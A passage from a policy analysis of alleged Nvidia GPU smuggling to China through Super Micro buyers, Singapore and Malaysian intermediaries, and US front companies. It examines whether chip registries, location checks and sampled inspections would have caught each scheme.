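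In about three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers allegedly went to China through Company-1. That is a fifth of what Company-1 bought over the two years. At an assumed price of $300,000 to $500,000 per eight-GPU server, it comes to between 1,000 and 1,700 servers, with roughly 8,000 to 14,000 GPUs.

### The audits and the Commerce inspection

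Super Micro's compliance team was already suspicious, and it put holds on shipments and started audits as Company-1's purchases grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre capacity for everything it was buying. He allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Super Micro's own staff to carry out an audit in late 2024.

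Super Micro's board was conducting its own review that year, after the accounting firm EY resigned as auditor. *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that a new board member, Susie Giordano, examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade the controls or knew that products might be diverted. Her sample may not have included any of Company-1's orders. If it had, the paperwork would probably have looked legitimate, because the defendants allegedly forged it.

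The August 2025 audit was more rigorous. Sun and Chang allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with dummy servers in Super Micro's boxes. Gerut reports hundreds of dummies for this audit, while the Justice Department refers to thousands over the whole scheme. Sun expected the job to take about 100 people, with forklift operators, meals and a 20-person shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. During the audit, Super Micro's compliance employee was allegedly elsewhere, being entertained at Company-1's expense. Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw allegedly replied, "That's spectacular!", and he was placing new orders within days.

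In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent an officer to do an end-use check. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared by unpacking some of the same dummies. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes, then repacked them. Surveillance cameras filmed them. When the officer came, Sun allegedly introduced himself as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered questions. The U.S. Department of Justice calls this an attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether the officer was deceived.

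As the hair dryer shows, a serial number identifies a server only if nobody has moved the label. Anyone who has the server briefly can copy the number or remove the label and keep it. An inspector with a perfect list of serial numbers could therefore find every number on it without seeing a working server.

Drawing on the case, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors compare the credentials of the people present with a list the company submitted in advance, which might have caught "Michael". They also recommend looking for tampered labels and testing whether the equipment works. A careful forger can get past a label check, but Company-1 would have needed working machines to pass the equipment test. Forgers can fake serial numbers even on the chips themselves, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and then confirming with attestation. A dummy could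 not have passed attestation, because the secret key would have gone to China with the real GPU.

### What the defendants have admitted and denied

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. He and Liaw had both pleaded not guilty at first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*. Accounts that date the guilty plea to November are wrong, because AsiaOne carried Reuters' report of it on 10 October. The four counts were for conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment had charged him with only the first three. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that the court will sentence him in September 2027.

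Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026) explains that the delay followed a grand jury's demand for documents from Super Micro that Liaw's lawyer argued could help the defence. Chang had not appeared in court by October. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the superseding indictment of December 2026 added Shuwei Shao as a defendant and alleged diversion on behalf of a company called Megaspeed.

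Super Micro's board announced in August that its investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. It had also dismissed or disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company rules. Sun's plea makes the general account more credible, but a jury has not yet heard the evidence against Liaw, and his part in the scheme remains an allegation.

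### What a registry would have shown

A registry alone would not have exposed the dummy servers. Super Micro would have entered Company-1 as the buyer of each GPU, and Company-1 would have confirmed the purchase and given an address. When the servers left for China, Company-1 would not have updated the registry. It would have remained the registered owner of thousands of GPUs at a plausible site, and the serial numbers in the registry would have matched the stickers on the dummy servers.

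Combining the records of several sellers would not have helped, because the alleged purchases were all from a single manufacturer, whose compliance team could already see how fast the account was growing. Someone at BIS might have asked whether the declared site could run so many machines. An eight-GPU H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 2,107 of them would need some 21 megawatts before cooling. That is the load of a large data centre, and the local electricity company would know about it. The false leases were allegedly meant to answer this kind of question, but they might have been less likely to convince a government official who telephoned the landlord.

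A good inspection would still have needed the registry. The registry could link each server's serial number to the public keys of the eight GPUs inside, so an inspector who picked a server would know which eight GPUs had to respond. Without that link, Company-1 could have kept a few genuine GPUs and used them to respond for any server the inspector picked.

A shipment tracker might even have helped the defendants. Company-1 allegedly moved the real servers into unmarked boxes and put the dummies in Super Micro's boxes. If those were the original boxes, a tracker hidden in the cardboard would have stayed in the warehouse and shown the box in its expected location. Only a tracker inside the server could have travelled to China with it.

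### When silence would have become a flag

The Justice Department gives only approximate dates for the spring shipments, so this example assumes that Company-1 received the first servers on 25 April 2025 and the last on 15 May. With the default grace period of 60 days, the first chips that had not reported would have been flagged on 24 June. The whole consignment would have been overdue by 14 July, at least two and a half weeks before the August audit.

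| Grace period | First flag | Last of the spring servers overdue | What could still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9 May 2025 | 29 May 2025 | The last week of the spring shipments |
| 60 days | 24 June 2025 | 14 July 2025 | The August audit and all later orders |
| 90 days | 24 July 2025 | 13 August 2025 | Orders placed after the audit, and perhaps the audit itself |
| 180 days | 22 October 2025 | 11 November 2025 | The December inspection |

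A flag in July would have come too late to bring back the $510 million worth of servers, but it could have stopped orders that Super Micro had not yet delivered, including the ones Liaw allegedly placed days after the audit. The Justice Department gives a single total for 2024 and 2025, so the value of those later orders is unclear.

Nobody would have mistaken this flag for ordinary breakdowns, since none of the roughly 10,000 GPUs in the spring shipments would ever have responded.

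The first flag could also have come much earlier. Prosecutors date the start of the scheme to around October 2023, according to AsiaOne. Any server that Company-1 had received by 30 June 2024, the end of Super Micro's fiscal year 2024, would have been overdue by 29 August, even before the audit with the friendly auditor. Company-1's purchases that fiscal year came to only $99.7 million, so at least $2.4 billion of the $2.5 billion was still to come.

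This earlier date is less certain. The Justice Department gives a number of diverted servers only for spring 2025, and Company-1 may have installed some of its first purchases in Southeast Asia. If it did, those GPUs would have responded normally to location checks and given the company a good record. But if the early servers also went straight to China, a location check could have stopped the scheme near its beginning, before the spring 2025 rush.

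A report that thousands of GPUs had never responded would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and Super Micro was a poor choice to receive it. Its compliance team had already put holds on shipments, and two of the people accused of evading those holds, Liaw and Chang, were a board member and a manager. The report would have been harder to explain away than unease about a fast-growing customer, but they would have had the chance to try. Nvidia could have refused to supply GPUs for Company-1's next order without consulting either of them. BIS could have sent its officer in the summer instead of December, with a list of the unresponsive GPUs.

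### Could Company-1 have blamed a slow installation?

Company-1 could easily have answered a flag by saying that the servers were still in boxes because the data centre wasn't ready. This would have been quite believable in the summer of 2025. Honest buyers in Southeast Asia also had a reason to order before 13 May, and some may have bought more than they could install. Power and cooling equipment often arrives late. A landmark server can't distinguish a GPU in a Thai or Malaysian warehouse from one in a Chinese data centre that blocks the check.

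If the people receiving the flag had accepted this excuse, the location check would have achieved little. Super Micro might have sent an auditor to confirm that the boxes were there, and the auditor would have found 2,107 of them.

But the excuse would have become less convincing with each new order. A company that can't install its last $510 million of servers has little reason to buy more. If such servers lose their value evenly over five years, leaving them in storage costs about $8.5 million a month in depreciation alone. Some buyers might accept that for a while to beat a deadline, but there was no deadline to beat after May 2025, when the Commerce Department announced it was withdrawing the rule.

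The excuse is also hard to reconcile with the alleged false leases. If Company-1 said it was waiting for space, that would raise questions about any claim that it already had space. An investigator could ask which building the servers were going into and when it would have power, then check the answers with the landlord and the electricity company.

A supplier could reduce its reliance on such answers by limiting how many unresponsive chips a buyer may have. For example, Super Micro could have refused to let Company-1 accumulate more than 200 servers that had never responded. At the assumed prices, deliveries would have stopped at $60 million to $100 million, and nobody would have had to wait for a grace period to end. The same limit would inconvenience an honest company filling a large new data centre, so it would have to be higher for buyers whose building and power supply someone had verified.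 The limit would be reasonable for a buyer with no working servers, but probably not for an established cloud company.

### How many boxes would an inspector have to open?

An honest company with a warehouse full of servers can clear itself by switching some of them on. The inspector would choose a serial number at random from the registry, have staff unpack that server, and connect it to power and to a laptop. The laptop would then run the attestation test on each GPU, using the public keys listed for that server. If the warehouse lacks a suitable power supply, the inspector could seal the server and take it to a nearby data centre. The test might take a day, which is much more work than reading a label but reasonable for a server that costs several hundred thousand dollars.

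A smuggler could hide a relay inside the dummy that connects to the real server, so the inspector would need to unplug any outside connection and time the reply. A signal's round trip from a warehouse near Bangkok to the nearest part of China, roughly 800 km away, would take more than 5 milliseconds.

If every server was a dummy, the first one tested would fail. In practice that would expose the fraud, although a single failure could also be a broken machine. If 1 percent of genuine servers fail to start, the chance that three genuine servers chosen at random would all fail is 0.01³, or one in a million. Testing three servers would therefore have been enough to expose the August display, which about a hundred people allegedly set up.

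A more careful scheme would mix genuine servers with dummies. The formula for random return requests, P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, applies here too, with P as the chance of finding at least one missing server. Solving it for *n* gives the number of tests that an inspector needs for a chosen P:

*n* = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − *f*)

The table applies this to the 2,107 units in the August audit, with each result rounded up to a whole test.

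| Share missing | Servers missing | Tests for a 90 percent chance | Tests for a 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 2,107 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 percent | about 1,054 | 4 | 7 |
| 20 percent | about 421 | 11 | 21 |
| 10 percent | about 211 | 22 | 44 |
| 5 percent | about 105 | 45 | 90 |
| 1 percent | about 21 | 230 | 459 |

These figures are slightly too high because the formula allows the inspector to pick the same server twice. Without repeats, about 220 tests would be enough for a 90 percent chance in the last row. Sampling evidently works very well for finding a warehouse of fakes but poorly for finding 21 stolen servers. Finding the warehouse matters more here because the alleged scheme made its profit through volume.

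The more servers an inspector tests, the more likely it is that a genuine one will fail. If 1 percent of genuine servers fail to start, an inspector who tests 22 at an honest site has about a 20 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. The owner should be able to repair the server, or move its GPUs into a working one, and repeat the test, so that a real GPU can still pass if the fault was in something else, such as the power supply.

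The owner must not learn in advance which servers the inspector will choose. Company-1 might have been able to bring 22 particular servers back from China with a few weeks' notice, but not with an hour's. The results should go directly to Nvidia or BIS with the GPUs' signatures attached, since a friendly auditor could otherwise report that everything had passed. The auditor could still refuse to do the test or invent an excuse, but could not produce valid signatures from GPUs that were in China.

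People who expected such tests could have installed the servers in Southeast Asia and let Chinese customers use them remotely, which would at least have kept the hardware out of China. They could also have run the servers at the declared site for a few months before moving them, but that would have required a real data centre and delayed every delivery, and the GPUs would have been flagged when they stopped responding. It would have been cheaper to use a new front company for each large consignment. Each company would have started with no history and a new 60-day period, and the spring 2025 shipments took only about three weeks.

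## What would tracking have shown in Singapore and Malaysia?

Company-1 allegedly wanted its servers only so it could forward them. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is harder to judge because it also has servers in rented Malaysian data centres. A company like that can keep thousands of GPUs where it said they would be while others go to China. A location check would have been good at telling the two groups apart, but it would not have shown who was using the GPUs that stayed. A registry would probably not have revealed the link between Megaspeed and the Japanese company that prosecutors say was meant to place orders for it.

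### The Singapore fraud case

The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip-off about servers that might contain Nvidia chips and were going to Malaysia, and possibly then somewhere else. AsiaOne reported that K. Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs minister, said in March 2025 that the tip-off had not come from any country. Some reports instead trace the case to an American inquiry into the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

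On 27 February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud: Alan Wei Zhaolun, chief executive of the Aperia Group; Aaron Woon Guo Jie, its head of sales; and Li Ming, a Chinese national who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. Prosecutors charged Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, in April 2026. In July they charged Luxuriate Your Life and three Aperia Group companies with false representation, The Straits Times reported.

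Wei, Woon and Lim are charged with conspiring between November 2023 and February 2025 to tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. Li allegedly lied to Super Micro twice in November 2023, by posing as an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and by saying that the company would hold the servers and lease them to others. Claiming to lease servers is useful for a front company because a supplier expects a leasing company's machines to end up with customers the supplier doesn't know.

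Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, as its Ministry of Home Affairs explained in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The charges therefore concern what the buyers told their suppliers. Preliminary investigations found that servers from Dell and Super Micro went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia.

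More is public about the alleged proceeds than about the goods. Police have barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Lim and Woon each face a charge over roughly S$1.2 million that reached their personal accounts, most of it allegedly from the fraud. All the defendants' cases were still pending in mid-November 2026.

A billing address in Singapore is weak evidence of where a chip is. Tan (2026), in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, reports that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's billings in one quarter, second only to the United States. But a Singapore minister told parliament in February 2025 that the products Nvidia sold to Singapore and physically delivered there made up less than 1 percent of its revenue. Multinational companies often pay from one country for equipment they use in another.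 A registry that recorded only the buyer's address would therefore have listed a large number of GPUs in the wrong country, even if every buyer had reported honestly.

### The 917 servers

The most recent Singapore charges concern the next step in the supply chain for some of the servers. On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, and Shi Bingzhe, 34, who was a director of the first and chief operating officer of the second. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports that the companies allegedly obtained 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025.

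Shi faces 41 charges in the State Courts of consenting to money laundering by the two companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). The property allegedly laundered was the servers themselves. Police allege that Shi had reasonable grounds to believe Aperia International had obtained them by fraud. Each charge carries up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both.

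The alleged route therefore runs from the suppliers to Aperia International and then to Superphi and NJ Global Financial. Police have linked the wider case to exports to Malaysia, but the charges against Shi don't include a final destination for these 917 servers. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* calls the servers "smuggled", which goes further than the charges. If each server held eight GPUs and cost $300,000 to $500,000, the 917 would have held 7,336 GPUs and cost $275 million to $460 million in total.

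A registry would have been more useful here than in the Super Micro case, where Company-1 allegedly bought everything from one manufacturer. Aperia allegedly used three suppliers, and a registry would have shown their combined sales to Aperia. Singapore's authorities said the servers "might" contain Nvidia chips. Anyone with a server's serial number and access to the registry could have looked up which GPUs it contained when it left the factory.

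If Aperia had recorded the first resale to Superphi or NJ Global Financial in May 2024, the entry would have contradicted its claim to be the end user. If only the buyer had registered the servers, each GPU would have had two registered owners, which would have been flagged immediately. Aperia could have avoided both problems only if neither side recorded the resale. The registry would then have continued to list 917 servers at Aperia's declared site, and a location check would have compared their actual location with that site.

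Suppose the first of these servers reached Aperia on 1 May 2024, and Aperia resold them at an even rate until the end of February 2025. If the GPUs never responded, the first flag would have come on 30 June 2024, when the default 60-day grace period ended. By then Aperia would have resold about 180 servers, with more than 700 still to sell. The flag would have come almost eight months before the first arrests led to charges, and it would not have depended on an anonymous informant.

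But the servers might have been running in Malaysia. In that case, a location check would have missed the alleged fraud, because it is too coarse to tell Aperia's site in Singapore from someone else's data centre in neighbouring Johor. The check would still have shown correctly whether the GPUs were in China, which is what matters for American export controls.

### Megaspeed and the order through Japan

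Megaspeed bought on a much larger scale. C4ADS (2026), a research non-profit in Washington, cites press reports that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, importing $4.6 billion worth from 2022 to 2025. The company's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, rents space in data centres there and brings in its own servers.

The superseding indictment unsealed in New York on 8 December 2026 is the Trump administration's most definitive allegation so far that Megaspeed helped smuggle Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). The indictment adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, as a defendant but does not charge Megaspeed. Shao, Liaw and Chang each face three counts of conspiracy, for violating export controls, smuggling goods and defrauding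 the United States. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and the U.S. Department of Justice describes Shao and Chang as fugitives.

The fullest account of the alleged order is Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted article based on the Justice Department's announcement and other news reports. Super Micro's compliance team put a hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025. Liaw allegedly kept working with Shao to get servers for Megaspeed and its customers in China. Sun, the broker who has since pleaded guilty, allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it could not pass Super Micro's compliance process. Liaw's alleged solution was for Sun to place Shao's order, for over 1,000 servers with Nvidia chips, through a company in Japan. He allegedly texted Sun that Megaspeed was the real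 buyer.

If the texts are genuine, the request to order servers shows that the hold was working well enough for someone to need a way around it, though it doesn't prove that anyone delivered the servers.

Prosecutors allege that Shao financed server purchases for Megaspeed and helped coordinate the shipments to China, according to *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026). He also allegedly used his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and for Chinese customers, including a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. One of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to the Justice Department.

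Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. The next month, Liaw allegedly told Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for Nvidia-equipped servers, and asked, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" If that is accurate, Liaw was still seeking business from Shao despite Super Micro's hold and Nvidia's refusal.

Megaspeed says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is holding an internal inquiry. In November 2026 it announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted GPUs. In the week before the indictment, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. Jensen Huang has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed, so Nvidia's assurance would be more credible if an outsider could check it. The attorney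 general has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law.

Nvidia's lack of evidence of diversion also depends on what it could see. A supplier with sales records and occasional visits can fail to find diversion because none took place, or because the missing servers were not on its list. With responses from individual GPUs, Huang could have told the lawmakers how many GPUs Megaspeed bought, how many had responded from Malaysia in the past month, and how many had never responded.

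### Could a registry have linked the Japanese buyer to Megaspeed?

A registry that listed only buyers would have shown a Japanese company ordering more than 1,000 servers, but not Megaspeed. Sellers would have needed other information to connect the two.

| Information | Who would have had it | Would it have linked the order to Megaspeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the buyer | Super Micro and the registry | No |
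| Owners of the buyer | Japan's company register, in part | Only if Megaspeed, Shao or an associate owned the company |
| Declared site | The registry | Yes, if Megaspeed or Speedmatrix already had GPUs there |
| Source of the money | The banks | Perhaps, if the payment came from Shao and someone knew of his ties to Megaspeed |
| Real customer | Allegedly Liaw, Sun and Shao | Yes, but none of them had a reason to enter it |

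Recording who owned the buyer may not have helped. Prosecutors describe a company that was to order on Shao's behalf. It could have been an independent firm earning a commission, in which case accurate ownership records would not have linked it to him. Tracing the money is more promising, because 1,000 servers would have cost at least $300 million at the prices assumed above. A sudden transfer of that size from a Chinese executive's businesses to a Japanese company would have justified an inquiry. But the chip registries researchers have proposed list chips, buyers and sites, and don't include bank transfers.

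A registry could more easily have shared the hold itself. Super Micro stopped dealing with Megaspeed under its own name in late February 2025, and Nvidia reached its decision at least three months later, in June. In between, another server builder could have accepted an order from Megaspeed without knowing Super Micro had refused. If Super Micro had been required to enter its hold in the registry, every seller would have seen it the next day.

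Sharing holds can hurt honest buyers, because a hold is based on suspicion and a company that one supplier has misjudged could be unable to buy from anyone. Server builders may also dislike telling competitors which customers they have turned away. BIS could reduce both problems by keeping the reasons for a hold to itself and telling sellers only to consult the agency before shipping. Shared holds would still not stop an order placed in another company's name.

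Any link in the registry would also have had to reach the compliance team, Nvidia or BIS, not just Liaw, who allegedly already knew that the Japanese company was a cover.

A location check would have been better than the registry at exposing the order, because it works without identifying who is behind a buyer. Suppose the Japanese company had declared a site in Tokyo and received the first servers on 1 May 2025. If those servers went to China, the first flag would have come on 30 June, before Liaw allegedly asked for another 256 servers in July. The company would have had to explain to Nvidia or BIS why none of its GPUs was responding, whatever its connection to Megaspeed.

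Japan is also far enough from China for response times to distinguish the two. The nearest Chinese territory is roughly 1,100 km from Tokyo, so a chip that replied to a landmark server in Tokyo in under 7 milliseconds could not be in China, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A GPU in a Tokyo data centre should easily meet that limit.

The servers might instead have gone to Megaspeed's halls in Malaysia. If they had answered a Malaysian landmark server, the registry would have shown a Japanese company's GPUs, declared in Tokyo, running in Malaysia. That mismatch would have been flagged immediately, and anyone visiting the building would have found Speedmatrix as the tenant. This is probably the most likely way tracking would have connected the two companies, but only if someone had carelessly let the GPUs respond.

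BIS's November 2026 rule requires a licence for five countries, and Japan is not one of them. A similar order through a Japanese company might still ship without government review, unless the exporter knew who the real customer was.

### Were the servers in Malaysia or in China?

Singapore and Malaysia have both been trying to find out what happened to Megaspeed's servers, mostly from paperwork. Singapore's police and customs service began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that the authorities found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed such offences. The authorities said they had asked for information about Super Micro and received little. Megaspeed and six other people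 remain under investigation.

Singapore wanted the American information to compare with what it already had. A registry is meant to match sellers' records with buyers', and investigators in Singapore could have done this in an afternoon if they had been allowed to search one. A registry open only to BIS would have left them still waiting for the United States to answer.

Malaysia's position changed within a few days. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later the ministry said that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and was checking with customs whether they had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Its officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant,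 but only as part of routine monitoring. On 19 November a deputy minister told parliament that customs and enforcement agencies would help review AI chip shipments, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

Customs records will answer only part of the question. Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips. Since July 2025 it has required one to export, re-export or transship high-performance American AI chips, but a server that left in April 2025 would not have needed that permit, so the lack of one proves nothing. If an exporter described a later shipment as something else, there would be no permit for it either, and the records would still place those servers in Malaysia.

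A location check would have measured where the GPUs were, which customs officers are trying to infer. Hainan is at least 1,850 km from Kuala Lumpur and Johor, so a GPU that responded to a landmark server in either place within 12 milliseconds could not have been in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. A GPU in a nearby data centre might respond in one or two milliseconds, so ordinary network delays would seldom have pushed it past the 12-millisecond limit.

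The GPUs that did not respond would have been harder to classify. They could have been in China, in a Malaysian storeroom, or on a network that blocks outside connections. The pattern of responses would still have been informative, because Megaspeed already had working data centres. If its $4.6 billion of imports had all been eight-GPU servers, it would have bought some 9,000 to 15,000 of them. Suppose that it had 10,000 and that 1,000 never responded. That would be 8,000 unresponsive GPUs out of 80,000, while normal failures, at 0.45 percent a year, would account for about 360 a year. Megaspeed could not easily have blamed unfinished buildings if the other 9,000 servers were running in similar buildings.

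The check would not have covered everything Megaspeed bought. Some of the hardware imported since 2022 may have been A100s, which the check would not have worked on, and some may have been networking equipment. The registry would have shown which GPUs were A100s, so investigators would at least have known how many they had to look for in person.

The same data could have cleared Megaspeed of sending its own GPUs to China. If every eligible GPU it had bought responded from Malaysia, Megaspeed could have published that result without revealing anything about its customers. The servers should be running, so its inventory auditors could still do something similar by performing an attestation test on every eligible GPU and comparing the results with a list from Nvidia. Counting boxes and reading labels would be much weaker evidence, given the dummy servers in the New York case.

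The list would need to come from outside Megaspeed, and even Nvidia's list might be incomplete. If the Japanese company did receive servers on Megaspeed's behalf, the sales records would list that company instead. Megaspeed could then account for every GPU it had bought in its own name, and the audit would not cover the order described in the indictment.

### Why a GPU's location doesn't identify its user

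A GPU's reply to a landmark server doesn't show whose program is running, who is paying for it or where that customer is. A GPU in Johor would send the same reply whether it was working for a Malaysian bank or a company in Shanghai.

This is common in Malaysia. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports an industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Malaysian rules don't require data centres to disclose their end users, but Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services.

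Nobody could verify compliance with that limit from location data. If a partner had 10,000 GPUs in Johor, all of them would pass a location check whether it rented 4,900 or 8,000 to Chinese companies. An auditor would need the partner's contracts, payments and usage logs, and would have to find out whether a customer with a Malaysian name had a Chinese parent company. The November 2026 rule on remote computing raises the same difficulty because it depends on where customers have their headquarters.

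The owner of the GPUs can be as hard to identify as the user. C4ADS describes a network of ultimate owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, its controlled GPUs needed a licence even in Malaysia. They could have been there illegally from the day they arrived, and each could still have responded to the landmark server in a couple of milliseconds.

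## Would a registry have stopped the front companies in Florida and California?

Janford Realtor of Tampa, Florida, and ALX Solutions of El Monte, near Los Angeles, were American companies, so they could buy GPUs without anyone reporting the sales to BIS. A registry might have stopped both, but only if it had covered domestic sales. Even then, Janford could probably have given a believable false address for its GPUs, because it was buying so few.

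### Janford Realtor in Tampa

Hon Ning Ho of Tampa and Cham Li of San Leandro, California, owned and controlled Janford, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors say the company never took part in a real-estate transaction. They accuse Ho, Li, Jing Chen and Brian Raymond of conspiring to send GPUs to China through Malaysia and Thailand between September 2023 and November 2025. Chen is a Chinese national in Tampa on a student visa, and Raymond's electronics company in Alabama allegedly supplied GPUs.

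The indictment covers four exports. The first two allegedly took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supercomputers containing H100s, and 50 separate H200s.

The group allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. Janford paid nearly $2 million to Raymond's company, as Peters reported in *Feds charge four with illegally smuggling Nvidia AI chips to China*. The group allegedly used fake contracts and shipping letters to get round the export controls, and none of the four applied for a licence.

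Raymond was probably not the only supplier. Peters mentions purchases from several vendors, and Ho faces four counts of violating the export-control law while Raymond faces two. Some of the GPUs may have come from sellers who didn't know about the plan.

Agents arrested all four defendants on 19 November 2025. The Justice Department's announcement does not explain how investigators first noticed Janford. In May 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) still described the case as allegations and reported that the government was seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s.

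### ALX Solutions in El Monte

PC Gamer reported that ALX was a three-person company, with Chuan Geng in charge of its finances and Shiwei Yang as its secretary. It was founded shortly after the October 2022 export controls began. Prosecutors accuse Geng and Yang of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China without a licence between October 2022 and July 2025.

In the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint Alleging They Illegally Shipped*, the first evidence came from export records, business records and company websites. These indicated that ALX had sent a shipment in December 2024, and at least 20 before it, to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of the supposed recipients had paid ALX, but companies in Hong Kong and China had, including the one that sent $1 million in January 2024.

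The December shipment allegedly had a false label and contained GPUs that needed a licence for export to China. The complaint describes the chip as the "most powerful GPU chip on the market", which probably means the H100. Investigators then searched ALX's office and seized the two defendants' phones, which contained messages about sending chips through Malaysia to evade American export laws.

Geng surrendered on 2 August 2025, the same day agents arrested Yang. A judge ordered Geng's release on a $250,000 bond. Neither defendant entered a plea at the first hearing, and both still faced charges in January 2026.

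The status of either case may have changed since. EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that one of the five American prosecutions it reviewed had produced a ruling excluding key evidence, but it did not name the case.

### What a registry would have shown at each step

The table assumes a registry that covers every sale, including sales between two American companies. The last row is about the location check instead.

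| Step | Janford Realtor | ALX Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A real-estate firm buying GPUs, if the seller entered the sale | A new three-person company buying GPUs again and again |
| Customer vetting | No data centre, or a false one | More GPUs than a small company could plausibly run |
| Export declaration | A company that owned controlled GPUs shipping goods to Malaysia and Thailand | A company that owned controlled GPUs declaring low-technology goods |
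| Transport | Nothing | Nothing |
| Arrival and storage | Nothing, unless the foreign recipient registered the GPUs | Nothing, or freight forwarders as the new owners |
| Inspection | A list of GPUs that Janford could not produce | A list of GPUs that were in neither California nor Singapore |
| Switch-on in China | Nothing from the A100s | Missing replies from the H100s, if American owners had to connect them |

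Almost everything useful happens in the first three rows, while the GPUs are still in the United States.

### Why a registry of exports would miss the first sale

Suppose a registry covers only exports, so a GPU is registered only when an exporter declares it. Nvidia sells an H200 to an American server builder, which sells it to a dealer in Alabama, which sells it to Janford. None of these sales is an export, so the registry has no entry for the GPU. Janford is the first company with a duty to register it. If Janford describes the GPU as something else on the export declaration, the GPU never enters the registry, and nobody knows to look for it.

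The Houston case shows that the first sale in a smuggling scheme can look ordinary. Lenovo told The Wire China that its deal with a front company there was "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer that had falsified its identity and paperwork. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

If the registry started at the factory, Nvidia would have registered the H200 before Janford bought it, so Janford wouldn't have controlled the first entry. If Janford then exported the GPU without updating the registry, the GPU would be missing from its registered address, and an official could ask the last registered owner to produce it.

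The Chip Security Act could leave the same gap, because it applies to exported chips. If the Commerce Department chose periodic audits at the buyer's site, and audited only foreign buyers, the auditors wouldn't visit a company in Tampa. If it chose firmware, Nvidia would probably install it in GPUs sold in the United States too, because it can't know which ones will leave the country.

BIS's November 2026 rule partly closes this gap by requiring a licence for shipments like ALX's, whose paperwork, according to EconoTimes, appeared valid when they left. The rule would help against an exporter who describes the goods honestly but lies about their destination. It would do little about H100s shipped under a code for low-technology goods, because the exporter would be hiding the fact that makes a licence necessary.

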